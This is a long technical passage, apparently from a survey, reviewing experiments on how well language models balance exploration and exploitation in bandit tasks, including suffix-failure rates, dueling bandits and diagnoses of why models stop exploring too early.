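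The model plays one round at a time. Each prompt describes the task, the total number of rounds and the results so far, and the model chooses the next arm. The main test is the hard instance, the same five-armed bandit that showed how a greedy algorithm can get stuck on a worse arm. Its best arm has a reward probability of 0.6 and the others 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The easy instance has four arms, with a probability of 0.75 for the best and 0.25 for the others, a gap of 0.5.

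Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five features of the prompt, with two options for each, which makes 32 prompts. The arms were either buttons to press or advertisements to show to users. The instructions either hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation or were neutral. The history was either a raw list of all rounds or a summary with each arm's number of pulls and average reward. The model gave either a single arm or a probability for each arm, which the researchers used to draw one. It either answered at once or reasoned step by step first (chain-of-thought). The basic prompt has buttons, neutral instructions, a raw history, a single arm as the answer and no reasoning.

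The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0 the output is deterministic, so any exploration has to come from the model rather than from random sampling. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning even when instructed to include it, so in some of its prompts the researchers repeated the instruction at the end of every message.

Each round of each run takes a separate call to the model, so these experiments are expensive. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 had 20 runs per configuration, for a total of about 200,000 calls. GPT-4 was slower and cost ten times as much, so it had only ten runs in each of ten configurations, plus a few longer tests with 20 or 40 runs of 200 or 500 rounds.

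### Why reward is a poor measure at this scale

On the hard instance, a run that always picks the best arm earns 0.6 per round on average, and a run that never does earns 0.4. Over 100 rounds, luck alone shifts a run's average by about 0.05 in either direction, a quarter of that range. More runs would reduce this noise, but GPT-4's average could still match that of an algorithm that explores well. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 pulled the best arm almost every time in some runs and hardly ever in the others. If the runs were split evenly between these two groups, their combined average would be 0.5. Thompson sampling earns about the same over the first 100 rounds because it is still exploring on many pulls. Over thousands of rounds it would approach 0.6, while the divided runs would stay at 0.5.

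Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted two symptoms of failure that show up early. Suffix failures are runs in which the best arm is never chosen again after some point. For $N$ runs of $T$ rounds, their frequency is

$$\mathrm{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{run } i \text{ never picks the best arm in rounds } t, \dots, T\right],$$

usually with $t = T/2$. In uniform-like failures, the model picks all arms about equally often to the end and makes no use of what it has learned. To detect these, let $f_a^{(i)}(t)$ be the share of the first $t$ rounds in which run $i$ picked arm $a$. Then take the least-used arm in each run and average over runs:

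$$K \cdot \mathrm{MinFrac}(t) = \frac{K}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a f_a^{(i)}(t).$$

Multiplying by $K$, the number of arms, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means all arms are chosen equally often. The value falls over time as a good learner stops choosing the worse arms.

A suffix failure suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model has stopped choosing the best arm for good, since a model that hasn't chosen it for 50 rounds could still do so in round 101. But on the hard instance, suffix failures are rare for UCB and Thompson sampling and occur in about half of greedy's runs.

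### GPT-4 on the hard instance

The table gives the results after 100 rounds. Each GPT-4 figure comes from ten runs, and each figure for the standard algorithms comes from 1,000. A greedy choice picks an arm with the highest average reward so far. The last column rescales reward so that 0 is the expected reward of a run that never picks the best arm and 1 is the expected reward of a run that always picks it.

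| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness ($K \cdot \mathrm{MinFrac}$) | Greedy choices | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% | 0.70 |
| Basic, with reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 78% | 0.35 |
| Basic, with summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
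| Basic, with hint | 70% | 0.05 | 59% | 0.45 |
| Basic, answer as probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning requested once | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 0.68 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning, answer as probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 49% | 0.37 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning requested repeatedly | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

The basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB even though half of its runs had stopped choosing the best arm, so ranking by reward would have been badly misleading. Adding only the reasoning, only the summary or only the hint did not help. The differences between 50, 60 and 70 per cent are too small to be meaningful with ten runs each.

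Asking for probabilities eliminated suffix failures but led to uniform-like failures. In a longer test of 200 rounds, GPT-4 spread its choices as evenly at the end as it had earlier and earned clearly less than the standard algorithms.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 made a greedy choice in only about half of the rounds, yet it abandoned the best arm as often as the greedy algorithm does. It tended to stay with one arm for several rounds, whether or not that arm had the best average so far. In 20 runs of 500 rounds each, more than 60 per cent ended in suffix failure, meaning that GPT-4 never chose the best arm again after some point, and the loss of reward was clear by the end.

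The other two models did worse. Llama 2 had suffix failures at least as often as the greedy algorithm, and sometimes much more often. Across all three models, only five configurations had suffix failures in fewer than 15 per cent of runs.

On the easy instance, most GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures and earned high rewards while behaving almost greedily. Greedy does fairly well there too. The chance that its first four pulls lock it into a worse arm is $0.25 \times (1 - 0.75^3) \approx 0.14$, compared with 0.35 on the hard instance, and a little exploration is enough to avoid most of these failures. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this to explain why another study of the time found that GPT-4 did well on a two-armed bandit with a gap of 0.6.

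They also tried to diagnose exploration from single decisions, which would take much less computation than whole runs. They gave GPT-3.5 histories of 30 rounds and recorded how often it chose the best-looking arm or the least-tried one. The standard algorithms provided no stable benchmark. UCB chose the least-tried arm 46 per cent of the time when the histories came from random pulls, but only 9 per cent when they came from UCB itself. Two of the GPT-3.5 configurations that failed over whole runs looked normal by this test.

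### Two readings of one success

The only successful configuration combined the hint, the summary and the repeated request to reason, at temperature 0. It had no failures in ten runs, but this is weak evidence, because a configuration with a true failure rate of 25 per cent would do the same about one time in 18. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 40 runs of 200 rounds and compared it with a version that used the raw history instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in 3 per cent of runs with the summary and 12 per cent with the raw history.

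These percentages correspond to one run and five runs out of 40. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the summary would still occur about one time in ten. It is therefore less certain that the summary helped than that the raw-history version is worse than UCB, which failed in 2 per cent of runs; the latter is fairly certain. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, a study that Krishnamurthy and colleagues discuss, gives some support to the idea that the summary helped. It tested a different kind of preprocessing, which weighted each result in the history according to how likely the model had been to choose that arm. GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded on the hard instance with this weighting and failed without it.

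Over 200 rounds, the successful prompt had a median reward of only 0.54, less than UCB (0.70) and even greedy (0.60). Krishnamurthy and colleagues count it as a success because in nearly every run the model pulled the best arm more and more often, much as Thompson sampling does. They expect the model to settle on the best arm eventually, but they did not test longer runs.

GPT-4's success with a summarised history can be interpreted in two ways. One is that GPT-4 could explore all along and only needed the right prompt. The summary contains the same information about the arms as the raw list, because pull counts and average rewards are sufficient statistics for this bandit, and GPT-4 still had to decide when a rarely tried arm deserved another pull. The other is that an outside program did part of the work by summarising the history, and in more complex tasks nobody may know how to write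 that program. Both interpretations are correct, but the first only concerns what GPT-4 could do in a bandit, and the second matters more to anyone who wants to use a language model as an agent.

### Newer models, with and without reasoning

The models in that study date from 2023, so their failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. Later models have clearly overcome one of the weaknesses. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025), a follow-up by two members of the original team, gave models a finished record of a five-armed bandit and asked for the arm with the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose the wrong one, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time, so it can extract the averages from a raw history, which may make an outside summary unnecessary in simple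 bandits. But the test doesn't measure exploration, since the greedy rule would also get a perfect score.

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models play full bandit games with their reasoning switched on or off, or set to high or low. The simpler of the two tasks has two arms with fixed mean rewards. Over ten rounds, all models had low regret, and they differed by about one bad choice. Over 300 rounds, OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models that reasoned at length had about as little regret as UCB.

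This result is good, but the bandit is much easier than the hard instance. The arms' means come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The typical gap between the arms is therefore about 3.6 times the noise, compared with 0.4 times on the hard instance, so the better arm is usually obvious after one pull of each.

To find out how the models explored, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula in which an agent picks the arm with the highest value of

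$$\bar\mu_a + \frac{\xi_a}{(n_a + 1)^{\alpha}},$$

where $\xi_a$ is random noise, $n_a$ is the number of pulls and $\alpha$ determines how fast the randomness fades with experience. The best value in theory is 0.5. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason by default, had values near 0, so their choices remained just as random after many pulls. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.29 without reasoning to 0.39 with it. For o3-mini the value was above 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as settling too early. However, another of their fitted formulas includes a separate bonus for uncertain arms, and by that measure o3-mini at its high setting sought out uncertain arms more than people did. The formula with $\alpha$ has no such bonus, so it may mistake deliberate exploration that ends quickly for a lack of exploration.

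The harder task has four arms whose mean rewards drift over 300 rounds, so an arm that was bad earlier may become the best. People had the lowest regret. Reasoning greatly reduced the models' regret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms, which assume fixed means. Even so, the models showed almost no tendency to check arms they were uncertain about. With only 15 runs per model, small differences in this task may be due to chance.

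More recent results suggest that reasoning improves how models use evidence more than how they gather it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which lights up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased one. Unlike in a standard bandit, only the final answer counts.

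The design let Guiomar and colleagues separate the loss due to poor sampling from the loss due to poor inference. They computed how often an ideal reasoner would name the right button given the presses that the player actually made. The gap between that rate and the 67.8 per cent success rate of perfect play is the sampling loss, and the gap between that rate and the player's own success rate is the inference loss. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points and the sampling loss by only 3.0. The best model, GPT-5 mini, matched the human success rate of about 61 per cent. But every model sampled worse than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

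The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the available button most likely to be the biased one, so poor sampling here is closer to a uniform-like failure than to lock-in. With little reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. After 15 rounds, the button it pressed had about a 25 per cent chance of being the biased one, no better than a random pick. With extended reasoning, that chance rose to 61 per cent.

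Models that answer without much reasoning still fail in familiar ways. In *TextBandit* (2025), which suppressed reasoning, the open model Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2 per cent of the time, but the larger Qwen3-8B did so only 37.5 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 31.6 per cent. Larger models evidently do not always explore better, although Qwen3-8B may have scored lower because it kept trying to reason when it should have given a short answer. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models not explicitly told to explore often commit early to poor arms. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had tried on average at most three of five abstractly named arms by turn nine. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, used noisy measurements on the wrong options when run with little or no reasoning.

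Suffix-failure rates for the frontier models of 2026 are hard to find. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration, measures them, but in two much older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Given the regret results, current reasoning models probably explore much better than GPT-4 did with its basic prompt. Those results don't show whether such a model would abandon the best arm of the hard instance in 1 per cent of runs or 10 per cent. Distinguishing between these rates would take many runs, since a model that fails in 10 per cent of runs has about a one-in-three chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

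### Choosing between two options

Some of the early failures might have been due to poor arithmetic. In *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed numerical rewards from the task by testing language models on dueling bandits, where the agent picks two arms each round and learns only which one won. This kind of feedback is common when people compare products or search results, because they can often say which of two they prefer even when they can't score either.

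Let $b^*$ be the best arm, which beats any other arm $a$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon(b^*, a)$. If the agent picks $a_t$ and $a'_t$ in round $t$, its regret has a strong and a weak form:

$$\text{strong} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\varepsilon(b^*, a_t) + \varepsilon(b^*, a'_t)\right], \qquad \text{weak} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left(\varepsilon(b^*, a_t), \varepsilon(b^*, a'_t)\right).$$

Weak regret stops growing once every duel includes the best arm, while strong regret stops growing only once the agent picks the best arm for both places in every duel. That choice is pure exploitation, because a duel of an arm against itself yields no information.

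Xia and colleagues tested five models over 2,000 rounds, mostly with five arms, and compared them with nine algorithms designed for the problem. They asked the models to reason and gave them a summary of wins and losses for each pair of arms. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed, but GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, found the best arm quickly and had lower weak regret than all nine algorithms when the arms had a consistent ranking.

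But GPT-4 Turbo never settled on the best arm. It kept comparing the same few top arms until the end, so its strong regret continued to grow. In the easier of the two tasks with a consistent ranking, the best arm beats the second-best about 71 per cent of the time. An agent that compares these two arms in every round has no weak regret, but its strong regret grows by 0.21 per round and reaches about 430 after 2,000 rounds. Both GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, treated duelling an arm against itself as impossible, although they were told in the prompt that this is how to get the maximum reward. o1-preview was better at moving from exploration to exploitation and had lower strong regret, but it did poorly on weak regret because it sometimes picked two inferior arms.

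The low weak regret partly reflects the structure of the task. An agent that chooses two arms at a time can keep a promising arm in one place and try others in the second, so exploring adds little weak regret. The advantage also shrank over long runs when there were ten arms, or when the inferior arms beat one another in a cycle. When Xia and colleagues inserted a false history in which every inferior arm had beaten the best one ten times, GPT-4 Turbo got stuck comparing inferior arms. Such bad luck rarely occurs naturally, and it could easily have been absent from the experiment's five runs per model.

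### From bandits to richer tasks

Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose bandits because an agent that cannot explore in them is unlikely to explore in harder tasks. A bandit agent can try any arm in one step, whereas reaching an untested option in a maze or a long programming task can take many unrewarded steps, so the agent has to plan as well as explore.

Still, failure in a bandit can exaggerate the problems an agent will have elsewhere. Lock-in on the hard instance comes from noisy rewards, and many real tasks have little noise. A program that fails a test will usually fail it again, so one try is enough to rule it out. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that even greedy always succeeds with a gap of 1, where rewards have no noise. Bandits with abstract arms also keep a language model from using its general knowledge, which can help it choose what to try in other tasks. This knowledge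 can also mislead the model, and in *Semantic Bandits* misleading arm names usually increased regret.

Success in a bandit is limited evidence of how well a model will explore in other tasks, because their histories often can't be summarized as briefly. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, called the context, before each round, and the best arm depends on it. With five arms and 200 possible contexts, there are 1,000 combinations, so 1,000 rounds provide only about one pull for each, and a list of averages per combination is hardly shorter than the raw history.

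Harris and Slivkins tested models on such problems without requiring any exploration. In the numerical version, the record included every arm's reward in each round, and the model only had to choose the best arm for a new context. GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but accuracy fell with more arms and more contextual information, and a simple linear regression beat every model. In another version, the contexts were objects in a room and the actions had meanings such as eating the food or leaving. Because the rewards did not follow a linear rule, linear regression found the best action only about 70 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.2 was clearly less accurate than that.

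## Why do language models stop exploring too early?

A language model might stop exploring because it misreads the record of past rewards, misjudges uncertainty, fails to act on its own reasoning, repeats its most frequent action, or relies on an option's name. Researchers have designed experiments to isolate each fault. Larger models and longer reasoning reduce most of them, but even recent models often fail to look for new options.

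### Untried arms

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, measured early stopping by action coverage, the share of arms a model has tried at least once. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 64 bandits, each lasting 50 rounds. With ten arms and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms and the other two tried 65 per cent. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25 per cent. Coverage hardly rose after the first ten rounds, because by then the models had settled on the best arm they had found.

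With 20 arms, even the largest models left 55 per cent of the arms untried. This is less of a failure than it seems, because UCB has to use 20 of its 50 rounds to try every arm once, and the two larger models had lower regret than UCB over such a short run. The ten-arm result is better evidence of a fault, because the models' regret there was clearly higher than UCB's.

When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every arm at the start, performance improved greatly. The models could evidently use results, and their main problem was collecting them. But the greedy rule also tries every arm once and can still get stuck on a worse one, and 50 rounds may be too few to reveal this failure.

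The researchers then fine-tuned the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to more reward, including reward later in the run. After 30,000 updates, both models had lower regret on new bandits. The 2B model's coverage fell at first but ended about 12 percentage points higher than before training. Adding a bonus of 1 for trying each new arm during training raised coverage further, from 50 to 70 per cent, and lowered regret. Exploring could already increase total reward without the bonus, so the improvement suggests that training on reward alone had not found the best strategy, which was also a problem with RL².

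### Misreading the history

GPT-5-mini always found the best arm in Harris and Slivkins's finished records, so misreading the records can't explain why such a model would stop exploring in a simple bandit. A summary can still help a weaker model notice what it hasn't tried. In *Semantic Bandits*, Qwen3-32B played ten rounds on bandits with three arms named with random strings. It tried all three arms when the prompt gave each arm's number of pulls and average reward, but only 2.0 to 2.2 on average when it gave the raw history. The summary lists every arm, including those with no pulls, which probably makes untried arms easier to spot. Each average comes from only ten runs.

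Language models find it much harder to learn from the record of past rounds as tasks grow. In Harris and Slivkins's contextual bandit experiments, GPT-4 was nearly perfect with two arms, one number shown before each round, and 50 past rounds. With five arms, five numbers and 1,000 past rounds, GPT-4o chose the right arm less than half the time.

They tried three ways to shorten the record:

- keep only the past rounds whose numbers are closest to the new ones;
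- group similar rounds and give each arm's average reward in each group;
- form such groups, then keep only the closest ones.

With two arms, two numbers and 4,000 past rounds, GPT-4 chose correctly about 80 to 90 per cent of the time with each method when it answered without reasoning. On the larger problem, GPT-4o performed close to random guessing with grouping alone. Keeping the closest rounds raised its accuracy to about 50 per cent. The combined method raised it to about 60 per cent, which was still well below the accuracy of linear regression.

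Letting GPT-4 write and run code raised its performance above GPT-5.2's on a small numerical problem, but the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without code. In a version that described the situations and actions in meaningful words, GPT-4o with code did worse than every other set-up. Misreading is thus largely ruled out as an explanation for failures in simple bandits, but not in tasks where a few averages can't summarise the history.

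### Misjudging uncertainty

An agent also needs to judge how reliable its results are. A high reading may come from a good option or a lucky draw. Measuring the same option again can help tell which, but it uses up a chance to try something new. *Explore or Confirm?* tests how models make this choice in a simulated laboratory campaign.

The candidates are 160,000 four-letter strings, of which only 7 per cent work. In each of 15 rounds, the model requests four measurements. If it requests a candidate that doesn't work, the simulator rejects the request and the model has to replace it. Each reading is the candidate's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of that value. The model's score is the true value of the one candidate it picks at the end. In the main version, the best candidate has a true value of 8.76, and the model starts with one whose true value is 6.87.

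The re-testing share is the fraction of measurements spent on candidates that the model has already ordered. Two further measures split the final shortfall. Let $v^*$ be the value of the best candidate that exists, $v_m$ the value of the best one the model measured, and $v_f$ the value of its final pick. Then

$$v^* - v_f = (v^* - v_m) + (v_m - v_f).$$

The first bracket is the exploration loss, which is large if the model never measured a very good candidate. The second is the selection loss, which is large if the model measured a very good candidate but picked a worse one.

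| Player | Re-testing share | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The scripted rule changes one letter of its best candidate at a time and re-tests that candidate once per round. All five models ended with a worse pick than the rule did, but not all for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured few candidates but chose well among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored almost as well as the rule but relied too much on single readings. In 78 per cent of its campaigns, it had measured its final pick only once. When the researchers replayed these campaigns and used the last round to re-test the top three candidates,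 they recovered only about a quarter of the selection loss.

The three models that re-tested candidates the most weren't simply losing track of their readings. Giving them a running summary of each candidate's readings, with the average and standard error, changed the share of measurements spent on re-tests by less than five percentage points. Even when the researchers removed the noise, so that a repeat could reveal nothing new, repeats took up roughly half to nearly all of the measurements.

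The models in that experiment were not told that the readings were exact. In a separate one-round test they were told, but repeats still made up 24 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's choices, 45 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 56 per cent of DeepSeek V3.1's. When the readings were noisy and the prompt mentioned the noise, these shares rose to 62, 95 and 94 per cent. Repeating more is the right response to noise, but the models already repeated too much without it.

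The right amount of re-testing depends on the task. On two landscapes based on real protein data, the best candidates differ more clearly, and the best scripted rules re-test at most 1 per cent of the time. Every model re-tested at least 11 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did reduce its re-testing, from 44 per cent to between 19 and 24 per cent. On one of the proteins, its average pick was slightly better than the scripted rule's, but this lead is uncertain because 12 of its 30 campaigns ended with the same candidate.

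### Knowing the right action but not taking it

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and act on the results. They counted the reasoning as correct if the arm the model scored highest also had the highest true UCB score. They reported that 87 per cent of the reasoning was correct, although the categories in their breakdown add up to about 90 per cent.

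The model reasoned correctly and picked the arm with the highest score in only 22 per cent of all rounds. In another 58 per cent, it correctly worked out that an arm it had never tried had the highest score, but picked the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues report that fine-tuning on reward narrowed this gap. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests in more detail how models turn estimates into actions. The task is a single decision with no exploration. The model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by a new case. It states the probability of a positive outcome in one prompt, and in another it decides whether to predict a positive outcome, given the penalty for each kind of mistake.

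Let $L(a, p)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ if the probability of a positive outcome is $p$. The true probability is $p^*$, and the best action under it is $a^*$. The best action under the model's stated probability is $a^{\hat p}$, while $\hat a$ is the action it actually takes. Total regret is then

$$L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*) = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^{\hat p}, p^*)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}.$$

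Suppose the penalty is 7 for a false alarm and 3 for a missed positive, and the true probability of a positive is 0.8. The average penalty is $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$ for predicting a positive and $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ for predicting a negative, which is 1 more. If a model outputs a probability of 0.6 and therefore predicts a negative, it has a belief loss of 1. If it outputs the correct 0.8 but still predicts a negative, the same loss is counted as an optimisation residual. Sun and colleagues divide these amounts by the largest possible regret, here 7, and average over nine penalty settings. The table gives their results for tasks with three features.

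| Model | Belief loss, reasoning off or minimal | Belief loss, reasoning on | Residual, reasoning off or minimal | Residual, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Without much reasoning, three of these four models lost far more by acting against their own estimates than by estimating badly. Reasoning removed nearly all of that loss. In a further test, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities, so that it only had to choose an action. It chose the right one reliably with reasoning, but only 87 to 90 per cent of the time without it.

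With five features, reasoning seems to make some models' estimates worse. GPT-5.4 Mini's belief loss doubles from 0.014 to 0.029 with reasoning, probably because the model counts only cases with exactly the same features. The true probability depends only on how many features are present, so the best estimate pools all cases with the same number, which provides much more data. When Sun and colleagues measured belief loss against the frequency among exact matches instead, it was about 0.011 with reasoning and 0.034 without, so reasoning apparently helped the model count exact matches accurately.

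Experiments by Sun and colleagues also suggest that estimating and acting are partly separate skills. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on a weather-warning task, asking for its probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Rewarding only accurate probabilities cut belief loss by 0.125 but total regret by only 0.024, because the model's actions did not follow its improved estimates. When this model was shown its own estimate while deciding, total regret fell by 0.111. Total regret fell by 0.184 in a model rewarded only for good decisions, but belief loss fell by only 0.020. Training a model to judge uncertainty better may therefore do little to improve its exploration if it doesn't use those judgements when it acts.

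### Copying frequent actions

Schmied and colleagues tested whether models simply repeat what they see most often. They built histories from random pulls, repeated the last arm up to 100 times, and recorded whether the model chose the most frequent arm, the one with the best reward so far, or some other arm.

Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent arm 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27B model chose it only 14 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent expected from random choices among ten arms. More repeats made the 2B model more certain of its choice and the 27B model less certain. But the larger model was mostly greedy instead, choosing the arm with the best reward so far.

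Fine-tuning on reward reduced the copying but did not eliminate it. In histories with at most ten repeats, the 2B model's share of frequent choices fell from 70 to 35 per cent, while the share that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8 to 35 per cent. With many repeats, the model still chose the most frequent arm too often. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the habit may come from pretraining, because small models trained to imitate recorded behaviour show a similar bias. The habit could also affect agents whose context holds entire earlier attempts, since they may copy a poor attempt as readily as a good one.

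### Trusting an option's name

Language models read the names of a bandit's arms, which bandit algorithms ignore. *Semantic Bandits* isolates the effect of the names by changing nothing else. The three arms always give rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the model has ten rounds. Normalised regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, divided by the loss from always choosing the worst, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Trying each arm once and then staying with the best loses 75 (25 + 50) out of a possible 500, which gives UCB's score of 0.15.

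In the clothing version, the model receives information about a user's preferences and climate, then recommends one of three items. The items are named with random strings, rank labels such as "Highest Reward", or types of clothing such as a tank top or heavy parka. Helpful names match the rewards, and misleading names are swapped between the best and worst items.

| Model | Random strings | Rank labels, helpful | Rank labels, misleading | Item names, helpful | Item names, misleading |
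|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With random names, Qwen3-32B explored as well as UCB, but it almost stopped exploring when the names suggested an answer. OLMo did badly even with random names, so names can't be its only problem. It scored 0.47, hardly better than the 0.50 that a model would average by picking an arm at random and never leaving it.

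In ten runs with misleading rank labels, OLMo never tried an arm other than the one labeled "Highest Reward", although trying another once sacrifices little reward over ten rounds. Trusting such a label is reasonable because it is usually true, so item names, which only suggest which arm is best, are a fairer test. With misleading item names, Gemini's regret was also much higher than UCB's. A warning that names might mislead reduced Gemini's regret from 0.56 to 0.18, which suggests that trust in the names was the main cause. The same warning lowered Qwen's regret only from 0.86 to 0.79 and had almost no effect on OLMo's. The comparison between models is imperfect because Qwen and OLMo could use at most 150 tokens to reason, while Gemini had no limit.

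The sign of the reward also affected exploration. When the researchers subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms returned −25, −50 and −75, OLMo's regret with misleading rank labels fell from 1.00 to 0.38. The differences between the arms hadn't changed, but a negative reward made the model much more likely to try another arm.

### Finding something new to try

A language model's knowledge can make names misleading, but it can also help when there are too many options to test. Harris and Slivkins asked language models to propose a short list of candidates, then ran UCB on the list for 1,000 rounds. For film recommendations, the reward was a user's rating from 0 to 1. UCB earned about 0.67 per round with ten films proposed by Qwen-2.5 and 0.74 with ten from Mistral-7B, compared with 0.57 with ten random films.

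In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and suggested titles, and UCB, not GPT-4o, decided which ones to test. The reward measured how similar a title was to the real one. In six areas of physics, lists of five suggestions earned between 0.68 and 0.83, while relevant titles from other papers earned between 0.39 and 0.52. But a single suggestion already earned between 0.63 and 0.81, so most of the advantage came from a good first guess rather than from a varied list.

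*Explore or Confirm?* uses letter strings with no meaning that could help a model guess which ones work. Much of the re-testing occurred because the models failed to come up with new candidates. The researchers gave the three models that re-tested most a list of ten untried candidates, each one letter away from one of the model's three best. The re-testing share then fell by 18 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. Without the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per 60-measurement campaign on one of the protein landscapes. With the list, the value of their final picks rose by more than three units, from about 1.

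This explanation doesn't fit the results of Schmied and colleagues, whose models left some arms untried even though the prompts named every arm. The risk of wasting orders doesn't fully explain the repeats in *Explore or Confirm?*. About 72 per cent of the new candidates that the three models ordered didn't work, but when the researchers made rejections free, repeats still made up at least 75 per cent of the measurements.

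### The effect of more reasoning

Larger Gemma 2 models copied less, and in tests by Sun and colleagues, reasoning nearly eliminated errors in turning estimates into decisions. The evidence on gathering information is less encouraging. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with medium reasoning effort in *Explore or Confirm?*, the share of measurements they spent on re-testing fell by 8 to 12 percentage points, and they measured 4 to 7 more candidates per campaign. Yet their final picks got worse, mainly because the best candidates they found were worse than before. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 16,000 reasoning tokens before a single round of orders and still usually picked a candidate it had measured only once.

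This fits the finding of Guiomar and colleagues that reasoning improved inference far more than it improved sampling. Schmied and colleagues got a more positive result with Gemma 2 2B. When they doubled its limit from 256 to 512 tokens per choice during fine-tuning, it performed as well as the fine-tuned 9B model. But the 2B model was also receiving rewards for its choices in training, so it could learn how to use the extra tokens for exploration.

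None of these experiments tests exploration in the strongest models at full reasoning effort. Schmied and colleagues mainly used models from 2024, and GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Its re-testing share of 44 per cent may therefore be a poor guide to how it would explore with more time to reason.

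## Does the reward in the context drive the improvement?

Language models often do better when the prompt contains their earlier attempts at a task and the score of each attempt, but the scores may not be the reason. The attempts also show what an answer looks like, and a capable model may notice its mistakes without a score. Experiments can test this by keeping the attempts and falsifying the scores. If a model learns from reward, false scores should hurt its performance, and scores that rank good attempts below bad ones should lead it to favor worse answers.

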